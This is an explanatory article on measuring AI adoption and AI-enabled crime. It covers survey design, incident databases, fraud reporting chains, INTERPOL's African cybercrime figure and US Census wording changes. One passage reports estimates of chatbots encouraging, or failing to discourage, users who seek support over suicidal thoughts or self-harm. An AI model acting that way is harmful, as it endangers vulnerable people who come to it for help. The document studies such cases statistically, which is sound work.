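# Measuring how AI is used and misused: interviews, surveys, usage data, incident databases and fraud statistics

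## What there is to measure, and how an event becomes a statistic

Measuring AI use means estimating how many people and firms use artificial intelligence, and how much of what they do involves it. Measuring misuse means estimating how often people use AI for crime or other deliberate harm, and how much the victims lose. Governments want these figures to help them decide what to regulate, and forecasters want them as a starting point for projections.

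Even the simplest of these figures comes in versions that seem to contradict each other. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve Board note, compared three American surveys from the end of 2025, which produced sound but very different figures. About 18 per cent of firms used AI, about 41 per cent of workers used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) in their jobs, and about 78 per cent of the workforce worked at firms that used AI.

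Suppose a town has ten firms. Nine are sole traders who never use AI, and the tenth is a hospital with 91 staff, 30 of whom use it. The firm-weighted adoption rate, which counts every firm once, is 10 per cent. The employment-weighted rate, which counts each firm in proportion to its staff, is 91 per cent, because the hospital employs 91 of the town's 100 workers. Only 30 per cent of the workers use AI themselves.

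### Use, misuse, harm and loss

Adoption is whether a person or firm used AI at all in a stated period. Intensity of use is how often they used it, how many staff used it, or how much of the work they used it for. The two measures can give very different results. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) studied 408 workers on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. All of them used ChatGPT at least weekly. The researchers linked the workers' ChatGPT histories to the 712,930 study submissions they made between December 2022 and February 2026. Sixty-eight per cent of the workers had used ChatGPT to help with a submission at least once, but only 1 per cent of submissions involved such help, and 21 workers accounted for nearly two-thirds of those. The 1 per cent figure is more useful for judging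 the quality of research data, because the 68 per cent mostly shows that workers know how to use ChatGPT this way.

Counting crimes requires a broad definition of misuse as any deliberate use of an AI system to do harm or commit a crime. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines misuse more narrowly, as harmful use that goes against the developer's intentions. It classes apps built to make fake nude images of real people as "harm by design" instead. This distinction is useful to a regulator deciding whom to restrain, but it is hard to apply when counting cases because, as Hoffmann acknowledges, outsiders usually cannot tell which model a harmful system uses.

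The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that runs a monitor of AI incidents in the news, defines an incident as an event in which an AI system contributed to actual harm, whether or not anyone meant it to. It calls an event that could have led to harm a hazard. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection, accept a "near harm event" as an incident, so the same near miss can be a hazard to the OECD and an incident in the database. The number of incidents also isn't the number of victims, because some entries in the AI Incident Database describe a single harm and others group many related harms into one story.

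Loss is what victims lose, usually measured in money. It doesn't necessarily rise with the number of cases, because one investor can lose more than a thousand people cheated of fifty dollars each lose combined. The total also depends on which losses the counting body includes. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which tallies complaints from the public about internet crime, excludes lost business, time, wages, files and equipment from its ransomware losses.

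The distinction people most often miss is between harm that AI caused and harm in which AI was present. Suppose a fraudster who has sent begging emails for years starts using a chatbot to tidy the grammar. Each fraud is now AI-assisted, which means only that the offender used AI, and the victims might have lost their money without the chatbot too. Hoffmann requires a direct link between the AI system's behaviour and the harm, while the OECD definition also includes harm that a system causes indirectly, so it covers more cases. Even a complete count of AI-assisted crimes would not show how many AI caused, because that requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use AI in their cyber operations, but treats the effect on the overall scale and severity of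 attacks as uncertain, partly because a rise in observed attacks could also come from better detection.

### Five kinds of evidence

Estimates of these quantities draw on five kinds of evidence:

- Interviews and official questionnaires: a researcher or government office puts questions to officials, executives or experts and writes up the answers. These people are usually a purposive sample, chosen for what they know or for variety, and so do not represent a population.
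- Firm and worker surveys: a statistical agency or research team draws a sample meant to mirror all firms or all workers, asks everyone the same fixed questions and scales up the replies.
- Usage data: the computers of an AI provider or payment company log each conversation or purchase as it happens, and analysts sort and count the logs.
- Incident databases: editors or software collect published reports, mostly news articles, and group those about the same event into one entry.
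- Crime and fraud records: victims complain to the police or another body, whose staff give each complaint a crime type and an amount lost.

Interviews can turn up a form of misuse before anyone has a category for it. In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026), an interview study of people who police harmful content online, one participant described AI-made child abuse material as having "dramatically risen as a new category". This is good evidence that the category exists and alarms the people who deal with it, but it includes neither a count of cases nor a total to compare a count with.

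The records that should show how much AI crime occurs are poor. The criminologist Marie-Helen Maras, writing for the United Nations' crime research institute, says "we don't really know" how pervasive it is. Maras writes in *AI crime* that countries have no shared definitions or categories of AI crime and no common way of collecting data on it. Agreed definitions would solve only part of the problem, because a case has to get through several steps before anyone can classify it.

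### From event to statistic

In a grandparent fraud, a caller using a cloned voice pretends to be a grandson in trouble and asks an elderly woman for bail money, and she sends it. For this event to become a statistic, she first has to notice that it was a fraud, perhaps when she rings her grandson that evening. Then she, or somebody who handles the case, has to attribute it to AI. The evidence for this is thin, because most people do not record their calls and a decent human mimic on a bad line may sound much the same. Maras writes only that victims "claimed to have heard" their relatives. Next she has to report the fraud, which takes some belief that reporting will help. Finally, an official has to record it in a way that shows AI was involved. Earlier FBI data often did not show this. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) points out that the data included voice-clone fraud in the total for business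 email compromise, a scam built around fraudulent payment requests to companies, without listing it separately.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same sequence for incident databases, as a funnel with additional filters for whether the database picks up a report and whether the report fits its scope. Each filter removes a share of the incidents that passed the previous one. For example, a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country would almost certainly be filtered out, because no single victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model.

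Crimes can also go unreported in one group and unrecorded in another. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research on Kensington, where residents of racially mixed communities were less willing to go to the police, while white working-class residents did go but the police tended to reject their reports. Neither case can be distinguished from an absence of crime in the final figures.

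Written as a formula, the chain is:

recorded cases = true cases × P(noticed) × P(attributed to AI) × P(reported) × P(recorded) + cases wrongly attributed to AI

P stands for probability, and each probability applies only to cases that passed the previous step. The order of the steps can vary, since a police analyst may attribute a case to AI after the victim has reported it, but the probabilities multiply in the same way. The last term covers recorded events that someone wrongly attributed to AI. The criteria for recording AI involvement can be loose. For example, the AI label that the FBI attached to 22,364 complaints in 2025 requires only that the reported information contain a reference to AI. Where ordinary fraud is much more common than AI-assisted fraud, small error rates matter a good deal. If 1 per cent of 100,000 ordinary frauds are mislabelled as involving AI, that adds 1,000 false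 cases.

In an invented country, criminals commit exactly 10,000 AI-assisted frauds a year. Between the first year and the second, banks and newspapers run a campaign about cloned voices. Victims of AI-assisted fraud become twice as likely to recognise that AI was used, and victims of other frauds become twice as likely to suspect AI wrongly.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True AI-assisted frauds | 10,000 | 10,000 |
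| Noticed (80 per cent) | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Attributed to AI (10 per cent, then 20 per cent) | 800 | 1,600 |
| Reported (25 per cent) | 200 | 400 |
| Recorded (90 per cent) | 180 | 360 |
| Wrongly attributed cases added | 20 | 40 |
| Published count | 200 | 400 |

The published count has doubled, although the number of frauds has not changed. To estimate that number, an analyst subtracts the false cases from the published count and divides the result by the share of true cases that pass every stage and are counted. In the first year that share is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.9, or 1.8 per cent, and 180 divided by 0.018 gives 10,000 frauds. In the second year the campaign raises the share to 3.6 per cent. An analyst who did not know about the campaign and still used 1.8 per cent would estimate 20,000 frauds.

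Criminologists have known this problem for decades from crimes that don't involve computers. *Surveying Residential Burglaries* (Brame, Turner and Paternoster, 2012) reports that American victims told the police about 59 per cent of household burglaries in 2010 and 52 per cent in 2011. If the true number of burglaries had been the same in both years, the number reported to the police would still have fallen by about 12 per cent. The police chief in Charlotte, North Carolina, credited his officers with a 7.1 per cent fall in crime over one year. He may have been right, but his claim assumes that victims were as likely to report crimes at the end of that period as at the start.

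Brame and his co-authors could make the correction because the US government runs a large household survey that asks people whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. A similar survey of fraud victims would help estimate how much AI-assisted fraud is reported. It would help much less with attribution, because victims may not know that software wrote the message used to defraud them.

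Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more trustworthy than levels, because a constant bias cancels out when periods are compared. This holds only if the probabilities at each step stay the same over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt that they do for the AI Incident Database: more public attention to AI brings in more reports, and incidents that have become routine attract less coverage. These effects work in opposite directions, and nobody has shown that they balance. Attribution is probably the least stable step, since what the public knows about AI changes from year to year.

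### Errors in asking and counting

Surveys and counts have weaknesses of their own, and most have standard names.

Coverage error arises when the list or channel behind the data leaves out part of the population, as a poll taken at a railway station leaves out people who drive. Incident databases built on news reports over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). They also capture sudden harms better than slow ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that a child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that anyone would report. Every account in its collection came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform rather than from a child.

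Non-response is a problem when the people who ignore a survey differ from those who answer it. Restaurant comment cards, for example, come mostly from customers who were very pleased or very angry. The Census Bureau survey behind the 18 per cent figure gets about 20,000 replies each round from a group of 200,000 firms. The missing replies do not bias the figure if the firms that did not reply use AI at the same rate as similar firms that did, but researchers cannot tell from the replies alone whether this is the case.

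Recall error occurs when people forget an event or misremember its date. Social desirability bias occurs when they shade their answers towards what looks good, as patients do when a dentist asks about flossing. The direction of this bias can change. Allen suggests that staff once had reason to hide their use of AI, when companies were nervous about security, and that senior managers may now feel pressure to claim that they use it.

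In July 2026 Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers. They asked 504 of them directly whether they had used AI on a study, and 11 per cent said they had. The others took part in a list experiment, in which each person sees several statements and reports only how many are true. Researchers add the sensitive statement to some people's lists, and the rise in the average count gives the share for whom it is true without revealing any individual's answer. This method gave 14 per cent. The difference is small enough to be chance, so embarrassment does not seem to have lowered the direct figure much.

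Yet 68 per cent of the workers whose logs the team could see had done it. All of those workers were regular ChatGPT users, but so were 63 per cent of the survey respondents. If those respondents had behaved like the observed group, the survey should have found at least 43 per cent. Some respondents may have forgotten, or had a narrower idea of what counts as help, which could explain part of the gap. The figure from the logs may also be too high, because the observed workers averaged about 1,750 submissions each, and even a classifier that very rarely makes mistakes could wrongly count a worker as having done it at least once.

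The missing denominator is the lack of a total needed to turn a count into a rate. A busy junction has more accidents than a farm track, but nobody can say which is more dangerous without a traffic count. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations in the United States involved someone seeking a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged the person or failed to discourage them. Conversations in which the chatbot did one or the other rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. The total rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so their share fell from 60 per cent to 33 per cent. The estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's published figures to every other company's chatbots. Even a rough total is hard to get for deliberate crime, because attackers do not announce their attempts and failed attacks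 go unreported. The same team could not classify the trend in either deepfake scams or cyberattacks when it tried its method on them.

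## Judging a government assessment built on interviews and questionnaires

Governments often have to respond to a kind of crime before anyone has counted it, so they ask the people who deal with it. A police organisation or a hired research team gathers the views of investigators, company security staff and officials, and publishes them as a threat assessment. Studies of how firms and government departments use AI often work the same way. These documents contain much useful evidence, but their percentages don't always measure what they appear to.

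### How researchers make these assessments

In a semi-structured interview, the researcher works from a list of topics but can change the order, ask for examples and pursue an unexpected answer. The interviewees are a purposive sample, and researchers often find more of them by asking earlier interviewees whom else to talk to. They usually stop when further interviews no longer bring up anything new.

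An expert workshop brings such people together. *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime* describes a workshop that the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, helped to run in March 2025. The participants discussed real cases, including some in which fraudsters used deepfake video to obtain bank transfers and romance scammers used multilingual chatbots to manage several victims. Workshops are quick, and they let people from different organisations compare what they have seen. But the participants hear one another's answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among experts interviewed separately.

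When a questionnaire goes to agencies, an official in each country or department answers for the whole organisation. Everyone gets the same questions, so the results are reported as percentages, like those of an ordinary survey. But an official who ticks a box about a nation's cybercrime is summarising thousands of cases, most of which they have never seen. The answer may come from a database or from memory, and the published percentage doesn't show which.

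### What asking experts can establish

Interviews are a good way to discover how AI is used and misused. If one in ten investigators has come across a particular scam, the chance that 30 randomly chosen investigators have all missed it is about 4 per cent (0.9 to the power of 30). Choosing interviewees for their knowledge should reduce that chance further. One detailed and credible account can be enough to establish that a practice exists, and follow-up questions can reveal how it works.

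Interviews can give early warning of offences that crime records don't yet have a category for. They also help statisticians decide what to count. The Home Office's *Understanding the cyber crime and fraud victim journey* (2025) draws on interviews with 56 victims in England and Wales about what happened to them and how they decided whether to report it. These interviews can't show what share of victims report, but they can show which obstacles to reporting a large victim survey should ask about.

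Interviews and questionnaires are poor at measuring how common something is. If three of 30 randomly chosen investigators had come across a particular scam, the true share of investigators could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 27 per cent. Even that range depends on random selection, so a purposive sample doesn't justify it. The share of investigators who have come across a scam is also not the same as the share of crimes that involve it, since one officer may have seen a single case and another fifty.

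Growth in AI-assisted crime is even harder to judge from interviews. An investigator who says it is rising is comparing this year's cases with a memory of last year's. The rise may be real, but the investigator may also be seeing or noticing more cases after moving to a specialist unit, taking a course on deepfakes or reading more about them in the news.

### INTERPOL's 55 per cent

INTERPOL (2026), through which police in 196 countries cooperate, said in a press release in August 2026 that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa". The figure comes from its *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026), which covers 2025. INTERPOL surveyed 49 African member countries and received 36 responses, with information from police, national cybersecurity units and judicial authorities.

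The report contains the results of a survey question on how often AI featured in cybercrime cases. The possible answers were "frequently", "occasionally", "rarely", "never" and "not sure". INTERPOL gives 8 per cent for "frequently" and 47 per cent for "occasionally", and adds them together. That total is not a share of reported cybercrimes, because the report does not count the crimes that involved AI.

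| Answer | Published share | Matching number of countries out of 36 | Exact share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequently | 8 per cent | 3 | 8.3 per cent |
| Occasionally | 47 per cent | 17 | 47.2 per cent |
| Either | 55 per cent | 20 | 55.6 per cent |

Both shares match a whole number of countries, but the total of 55 per cent doesn't quite, because 20 out of 36 rounds to 56 per cent and 19 out of 36 to 53. The total comes to 55 only if someone rounds the two shares before adding them. Most likely, 20 countries reported seeing AI in cybercrime cases at least occasionally, and the 55 per cent is a share of countries, not of crimes.

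This is an inference, since INTERPOL publishes neither the number of countries behind each answer nor the full wording of the question. The answers to another question, about how present scam centres were in each country, support it. The six published shares match 3, 6, 12, 5, 6 and 4 countries, which add up to 36. For that question, INTERPOL does describe the combined result, 72 per cent, as a share of countries.

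The difference matters because the same 36 answers are compatible with very different amounts of crime involving AI. Suppose each country recorded 1,000 cybercrimes. If "frequently" meant that AI featured in 40 per cent of cases, "occasionally" in 5 per cent, and the remaining answers in 1 per cent, then AI featured in 2,210 of the 36,000 crimes, or about 6 per cent. If the officials had 80, 30 and 10 per cent in mind, AI featured in 9,100, or about 25 per cent. Countries actually record very different numbers of crimes, but the survey counts each country equally.

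Even as a statement about countries, the figure is uncertain, because 13 of the 49 countries did not reply. The response rate ranged from 56 per cent in East Africa to 94 per cent in West Africa. The share of all 49 countries answering "occasionally" or "frequently" could be anywhere from 41 per cent, if none of the 13 would have given those answers, to 67 per cent, if all of them would have.

Respondents may also have been unable to recognise AI reliably. INTERPOL reports that only 22 per cent of digital forensic units, the teams that examine computers and phones for evidence, had a working knowledge of AI-driven threats. (That figure matches 8 of 36, so it too may be a share of countries.) Investigators without this knowledge could easily miss a phishing email that a chatbot wrote, or wrongly attribute a scam email to AI because its grammar is good. The survey can't show which mistake is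 more common.

INTERPOL calls the 55 per cent a dramatic increase from previous years, but gives no earlier figure for the same question. Some of the report's evidence that particular threats exist also needs careful reading. For example, INTERPOL first presents PromptLock, a program that uses generative AI to write ransomware code, as an emerging strain, but later acknowledges that it is still a concept from academic research.

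### The check against company data

INTERPOL addressed the weakness of relying on officials' answers by cross-referencing the survey with data from private-sector partners, which it says it did to "eliminate reporting bias". A second source can expose bias in the first if it measures the same thing and doesn't have the same blind spots. But none of the partners' data series in the report measures how often criminals used AI.

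The security company TrendAI supplied detections of malware, fraudulent business email and sextortion, which is blackmail with intimate images. Fortinet counted botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. The Shadowserver Foundation counted systems with known security holes, Mastercard classified attacks by method, and S2W tracked African data on dark web forums. Any of these numbers could rise or fall without a change in criminals' use of AI.

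INTERPOL's press release lists TrendAI's 600,000 sextortion detections under AI-enabled threats, but according to the report, the campaigns were mostly mass emails from a botnet that threatened to release intimate content. The sender of such an email doesn't need any image of the victim, real or fake.

The report does quote one AI-related increase, a sevenfold rise in deepfake incidents reported by the identity-checking company Smile ID. But INTERPOL does not name Smile ID as a partner, and the rise took place during 2024, before the year the survey covers.

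Company data have biases too. South Africa accounted for 92 per cent of TrendAI's ransomware detections in Africa. The country may well suffer more ransomware than its neighbours, but TrendAI can detect attacks only on systems it observes, and it probably has more customers in a country with more computers. The partners' data are useful evidence about malware and insecure systems, but they can't correct the survey's answers about AI.

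### How the figures spread

The claim grew stronger as it moved away from the survey. Officials had answered "occasionally" or "frequently". In the report, these answers became 55 per cent of cases that "involved AI in some capacity", and in the press release AI was "enabling" them. The OECD's incident monitor, which uses software to sort news stories, then listed the claim as *AI Drives 55% of Cybercrime Across Africa*. The software classed the story as an incident rather than a hazard, on the grounds that the harm had already happened. Anyone who counts the monitor's entries will therefore count a summary of a year's crime across a continent as one incident, the same as a single fraud.

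The machine-written summary in the entry also attributes $484 million in losses to criminals' use of AI. The figure is for cybercrime losses whether or not AI was used, and it probably covers one police operation rather than a year of cybercrime in Africa. INTERPOL's report says reported cybercrime losses in Africa rose from $192 million to $484 million between 2024 and 2025, and cites Microsoft's annual security report. Microsoft's announcement of that report, *New cyberthreats such as AI-enhanced phishing can boost the profitability of attacks* (2025), credits the World Economic Forum. The World Economic Forum's *Cybercrime Atlas* (2025) gives losses of $192,976,558 and $484,965,199 for two police operations, Serengeti in 2024 and Serengeti 2.0 in 2025, and cites INTERPOL as its source.

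So INTERPOL appears to have cited its own figures by way of two other organisations. In the process, losses from the cases that police pursued came to be presented as losses for all of Africa. It is also doubtful that the losses were all in Africa, because ABC News' *Interpol clamps down on cybercrime and arrests over 1,000 suspects in Africa* described the 2024 losses as worldwide.

A single case accounts for the whole increase in losses between the 2024 and 2025 operations. INTERPOL's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks, recover millions* (2025) describes a Zambian investment fraud with 65,000 victims and estimated losses of $300 million. Without it, losses in the 2025 operation were about $185 million, slightly less than in 2024. The 2026 press release attributes the rise mainly to AI-facilitated scams, stolen login details and automated deception. But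 INTERPOL's earlier account of the Zambian fraud describes large advertising campaigns and a set of apps, and does not mention AI.

### Two kinds of interview in one British study

The word "interview" covers two methods that produce different evidence, and *AI Adoption Research* (2026) used both. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) hired two research companies to do the work. Between February and May 2025, interviewers telephoned private businesses with at least five employees and completed 3,500 structured survey interviews, averaging 20 minutes each. In a structured interview, the interviewer reads out set questions and records most answers in fixed categories.

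The researchers took the sample from a commercial database of businesses. They included extra firms from sectors where they expected more AI use, then weighted the replies to restore the true mix of sizes and sectors. They found that 16 per cent of businesses used AI, ranging from 14 per cent of the smallest firms to 36 per cent of large ones. In a simple random sample of 3,500 businesses, chance would typically move a figure like this by little more than one percentage point either way, and weighting usually widens that margin somewhat.

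The team also held qualitative interviews with 100 of the surveyed businesses that had agreed to a further conversation. These lasted up to an hour and explored the firms' thinking in more depth. The researchers chose the firms to cover a range of sizes and sectors and to include both users and non-users of AI, so the share of AI users among the 100 is not an estimate of the share in the wider economy.

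Interviewees who used AI tended to believe that most businesses did too. Someone at a very small transport and storage firm said everyone seemed to be using it, but in the survey, 90 per cent of firms in that sector neither used AI nor planned to.

The mistake is understandable, because the firms that talk about AI are mostly the ones that use it. It is also useful to know about, because many adopters said they had taken up AI mainly to stay competitive, so an exaggerated idea of how common AI is may be making it more common. The survey figure alone would not have shown this. But an official who had only the qualitative interviews, and believed what the users said, could have reported that most British businesses used AI when the true figure was about one in six.

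The survey also leaves out shadow AI, meaning AI that staff use without their employer's knowledge. DSIT acknowledges that this is because the interviewers asked for the person responsible for technology. Confidential interviews with staff could establish that some use AI this way and why they hide it, but estimating how many do would require a survey of workers.

### Case files, forum posts and inventories

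Europol, the European Union's police agency, based *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) mainly on intelligence from major investigations it supported in 2025, rather than on a questionnaire. It also drew on the knowledge of its own specialists. Europol describes the material as primarily qualitative and the view as centred on law enforcement. This is good evidence of how criminals work. For instance, Europol reports that fraud centres use voice chatbots to screen many potential victims, so that human callers can concentrate on the promising ones.

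The selection is narrow, though. A case has to come to the attention of the police and then become part of a major investigation supported by Europol, so small and undetected frauds are likely to be missing. Europol's statement that generative AI "continued to accelerate" online fraud is the judgement of well-placed investigators rather than a measured growth rate.

The Alan Turing Institute relied more on interviews and consultation. Its report, *AI and Serious Online Crime* (Burton, 2025), found that criminals' use of AI was still at an early stage but that there was emerging evidence of a substantial acceleration. The research took four months and involved extensive consultation and interviews with government, industry and police in the UK and Europe, according to Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*. The report recommended a national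 taskforce to collate police data and log criminal groups' use of AI, which would supply the kind of record needed to test the claim of acceleration.

A later study from the same Turing centre reached a more sceptical conclusion. Researchers from three universities analysed more than 100 million posts on cybercrime forums and found that most offenders lacked the skills and resources to use AI effectively, according to Digital Watch's *Cybercrime communities face skills gap despite rise of AI tools*. Both findings could be right, since a few skilled groups could be speeding up while most others struggle. Police and security companies mostly meet offenders whose attacks had some success, while forums also attract beginners, and the most capable groups may not discuss their methods there. The disagreement is still a good reason not to assume that the interviewees' impression of acceleration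 applies to cybercriminals in general.

The Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, interviewed current and former technologists across eight federal agencies for *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). It also used the inventories of AI uses that US federal agencies have to publish, although the Defense Department and some intelligence agencies are exempt. It found that the listed uses rose from 710 in 2023 to more than 3,600 in 2025.

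Those interviews showed that agencies had counted uses of AI differently. Some had listed statistical programming languages such as R, occasionally more than once, and others had not. Some had listed the same tool several times for different offices. Clearer reporting instructions probably also raised the total, and the number of agencies that submitted an inventory rose from 21 to 41. The average per reporting agency rose from about 34 uses to about 88, a 2.6-fold increase, compared with a fivefold increase in the total. Brookings still thinks that some of the growth is real, and it probably is, but a forecast based on the fivefold increase would project changes in reporting as well as changes in use.

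### Checks for a reader

These checks need little more than the published document and a calculator:

- Find the question and the possible answers. If the answers are words such as "occasionally", they cannot produce a percentage of crimes.
- Multiply each percentage by the number of respondents. If the results keep landing close to whole numbers, the percentages are probably shares of respondents.
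- Recalculate the main figure as if everyone who didn't reply had said yes, and then as if they had all said no.
- Consider how the respondents could have known the answer. They need records or direct experience, and for AI-assisted crime they also need some ability to recognise AI.
- For a claim of growth, look for an earlier answer to the same question from similar respondents.
- If a second source is supposed to confirm the first, check that it measures the same thing.
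- Follow a borrowed figure back to whoever first counted it, and see what they counted.

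## Estimating how many firms and workers use AI

Surveys of firms and workers are more systematic than officials' impressions, but their results differ widely. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of business adoption ranging from 5.4 per cent for American firms in February 2024 to 88 per cent in a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey. Growth in adoption between the two dates explains only a small part of the difference.

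Survey designers have to decide whom to ask, what to count as use, what period to ask about and how to weight the answers. Each decision can change the result by many percentage points.

### Whom to ask

The US Census Bureau uses its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to ask businesses whether they use AI. Each year it draws about 1.2 million businesses from a government register and splits them into six groups, which take turns so that each business gets the questionnaire once every 12 weeks. Replying is voluntary, and the survey leaves out farms, railways, public administration and businesses without employees, according to the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). The newest figure, for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, is 25.0 per cent of businesses using AI, up from 17.3 per cent a year earlier, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*,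 which republishes the Bureau's data.

The Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, includes quarterly questions on generative AI that usually get between 5,000 and 6,000 replies. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) gives the main question for workers as "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" In November 2025, 41 per cent of workers said yes. The UK's statistics office, ONS, quotes a figure of 43 per cent for early 2026.

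The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveys executives at about 1,000 firms each month through an online panel called the Survey of Business Uncertainty. Recruiters first confirm each executive's identity by telephone, and participants are not paid. In November 2025, the bank gave panel members a list of seven kinds of technology, including text generation, robotics and machine learning for data, and they ticked the ones their firm used. About 70 per cent of the 1,032 respondents ticked at least one, or 78 per cent when weighted by employment.

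Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a survey in 32 countries that asks firms with at least ten staff whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies for any business purpose. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) puts the average share of EU firms using AI in production at about 4 per cent and reports that use for any purpose is about five times as common, which implies an overall rate of roughly 20 per cent.

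| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Period | Latest figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (US) | Someone at each business | AI in any business function | Last two weeks | 25 per cent of firms, October 2026 |
| Real-Time Population Survey (US) | Workers aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI for the job | Not stated in the main question | 43 per cent of workers, early 2026 |
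| Survey of Business Uncertainty (US) | Executives | Any of seven kinds of technology | Current use | 78 per cent, employment-weighted, November 2025 |
| Eurostat enterprise survey (32 countries) | Firms with 10 or more staff | Any of eight technologies | Current use | Roughly 20 per cent of EU firms, about 2025 |

Yotzov and colleagues, who helped design the executive survey's AI questions, argue that senior executives are the best people to ask. They say the Census Bureau's respondents typically aren't executives and may not know what the rest of the firm does. They are also wary of surveys that pay people to answer online, such as McKinsey's, because some respondents only pretend to be executives. Nearly nine in ten respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey reported regular AI use at their organisation, but Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, notes that 36 per cent of the respondents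 worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, which is an unusually high share.

The Atlanta panel also has a selection problem, since it consists of executives who agreed to answer a central bank's questions every month. To show that it is representative, Yotzov and colleagues compare ten years of its answers on sales and employment with national totals, and find that the two move closely together. This is good evidence about sales and employment, but it doesn't show that the panel's firms are typical in their use of AI. Executives who like answering online surveys could well be keener on software than most.

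### What to count as use

From September 2023 the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. In November 2025 it replaced this phrase with "in any of its business functions". Measured adoption rose from about 10 per cent to about 17, and the Bureau started a new series. A government shutdown had stopped the survey for six weeks just before the change, leaving a gap between the two series.

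Very little of the jump can have been real growth. According to Allen, the old measure rose by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025, or about a third of a point a month. At that pace, adoption would have risen by less than one point during the gap.

The increase varied by industry. In professional services, which include law and accountancy, the measured rate rose by about half, to 33 per cent. In manufacturing it more than doubled, from about 5 per cent to about 12 per cent. The old question probably missed a larger share of the manufacturers that used AI, because a factory that uses AI to write advertisements isn't using it to produce goods, whereas a law firm that uses AI to draft contracts is using it to produce its service.

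The best argument for the change comes from interviews in which the Bureau asked respondents how they had understood the old question. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the findings. Some businesses thought the question didn't apply to them because they did not see themselves as producers of goods or services. Others answered no, then described using AI for hiring, accounting or research. Ramp is not neutral, since it sells corporate payment cards and publishes a rival estimate based on its customers' payments, which was 46.6 per cent that December, but the Bureau conducted the interviews itself.

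The main argument against the change is that it broke the only frequent official record of how fast adoption had grown since 2023. According to Ramp, a Census economist who had worked on the survey opposed the change for that reason. Another objection is that trivial uses count under the new wording. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the Bureau had framed the original question around production to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails.

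The new question is a better measure of adoption. A firm that screens job applicants with AI is using AI in any ordinary sense, so a yes-or-no measure should include it. The objection about trivial uses is fair, but neither wording can distinguish a firm that uses AI once a fortnight from one that depends on it. The Bureau could more easily have avoided losing the trend. It sends out about 200,000 questionnaires every two weeks, so it could have asked a random half of the sample the old question for a few months and measured the effect of the wording directly.

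The old wording had already misled people. In November 2025 The Economist used responses to the old question to estimate that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by a percentage point to 11 per cent, and called demand for the technology "surprisingly flimsy". The fall may have been noise or a real drop in the narrow kind of use that the question covered, but it was weak evidence about demand for AI in general. The Bureau announced its new question within weeks of the article.

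### A test against European data

Economists writing for the St. Louis Fed, three of whom also run the Real-Time Population Survey, tested whether the old wording could explain why AI adoption looked so low in official US figures. They used Eurostat's survey, which records both whether a firm uses AI and what it uses it for. Among EU firms that use AI, about 21 per cent use it in production and 35 per cent use it for marketing or sales. Countries with more use in production also have more use overall, so the economists could estimate the relationship between the two.

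They then applied this relationship to the United States. In early 2025 about 7 per cent of American firms said they used AI in producing goods or services, which in Europe would correspond to an overall rate of 34 per cent. When the Bureau broadened its question that November, the overall rate was 17 per cent. Use in production had by then risen to 10 per cent, for which the same method predicts an overall rate of 45.4 per cent, so the error was larger than the first comparison suggests.

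The test got the direction right but the size badly wrong. Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten staff, but the St. Louis Fed economists rule this out as the explanation because leaving those firms out of the American data makes little difference. They think a more likely cause is that Eurostat shows firms a list of eight technologies, while the Census Bureau asks a single general question with a few examples. A shop owner who says no to "artificial intelligence" might still tick a box for software that writes product descriptions. As evidence, they note that special editions of the Census survey, which asked more detailed questions, found higher rates of AI use.

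The European relationship may also not hold in America. Eurostat asks about production alongside marketing, accounting and other purposes, so firms can report each use separately. The old American question asked only about production, and some firms that used AI only for marketing may have said yes to it. If so, the 7 per cent already included some of the uses that the method then added, and each percentage point wrongly counted as production would raise the prediction by nearly four points.

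The economists conclude that the gap between firms' and workers' AI use in the American data was mostly illusory. The test does not support so strong a conclusion, because at least half of the predicted adoption did not appear.

### The question changes again

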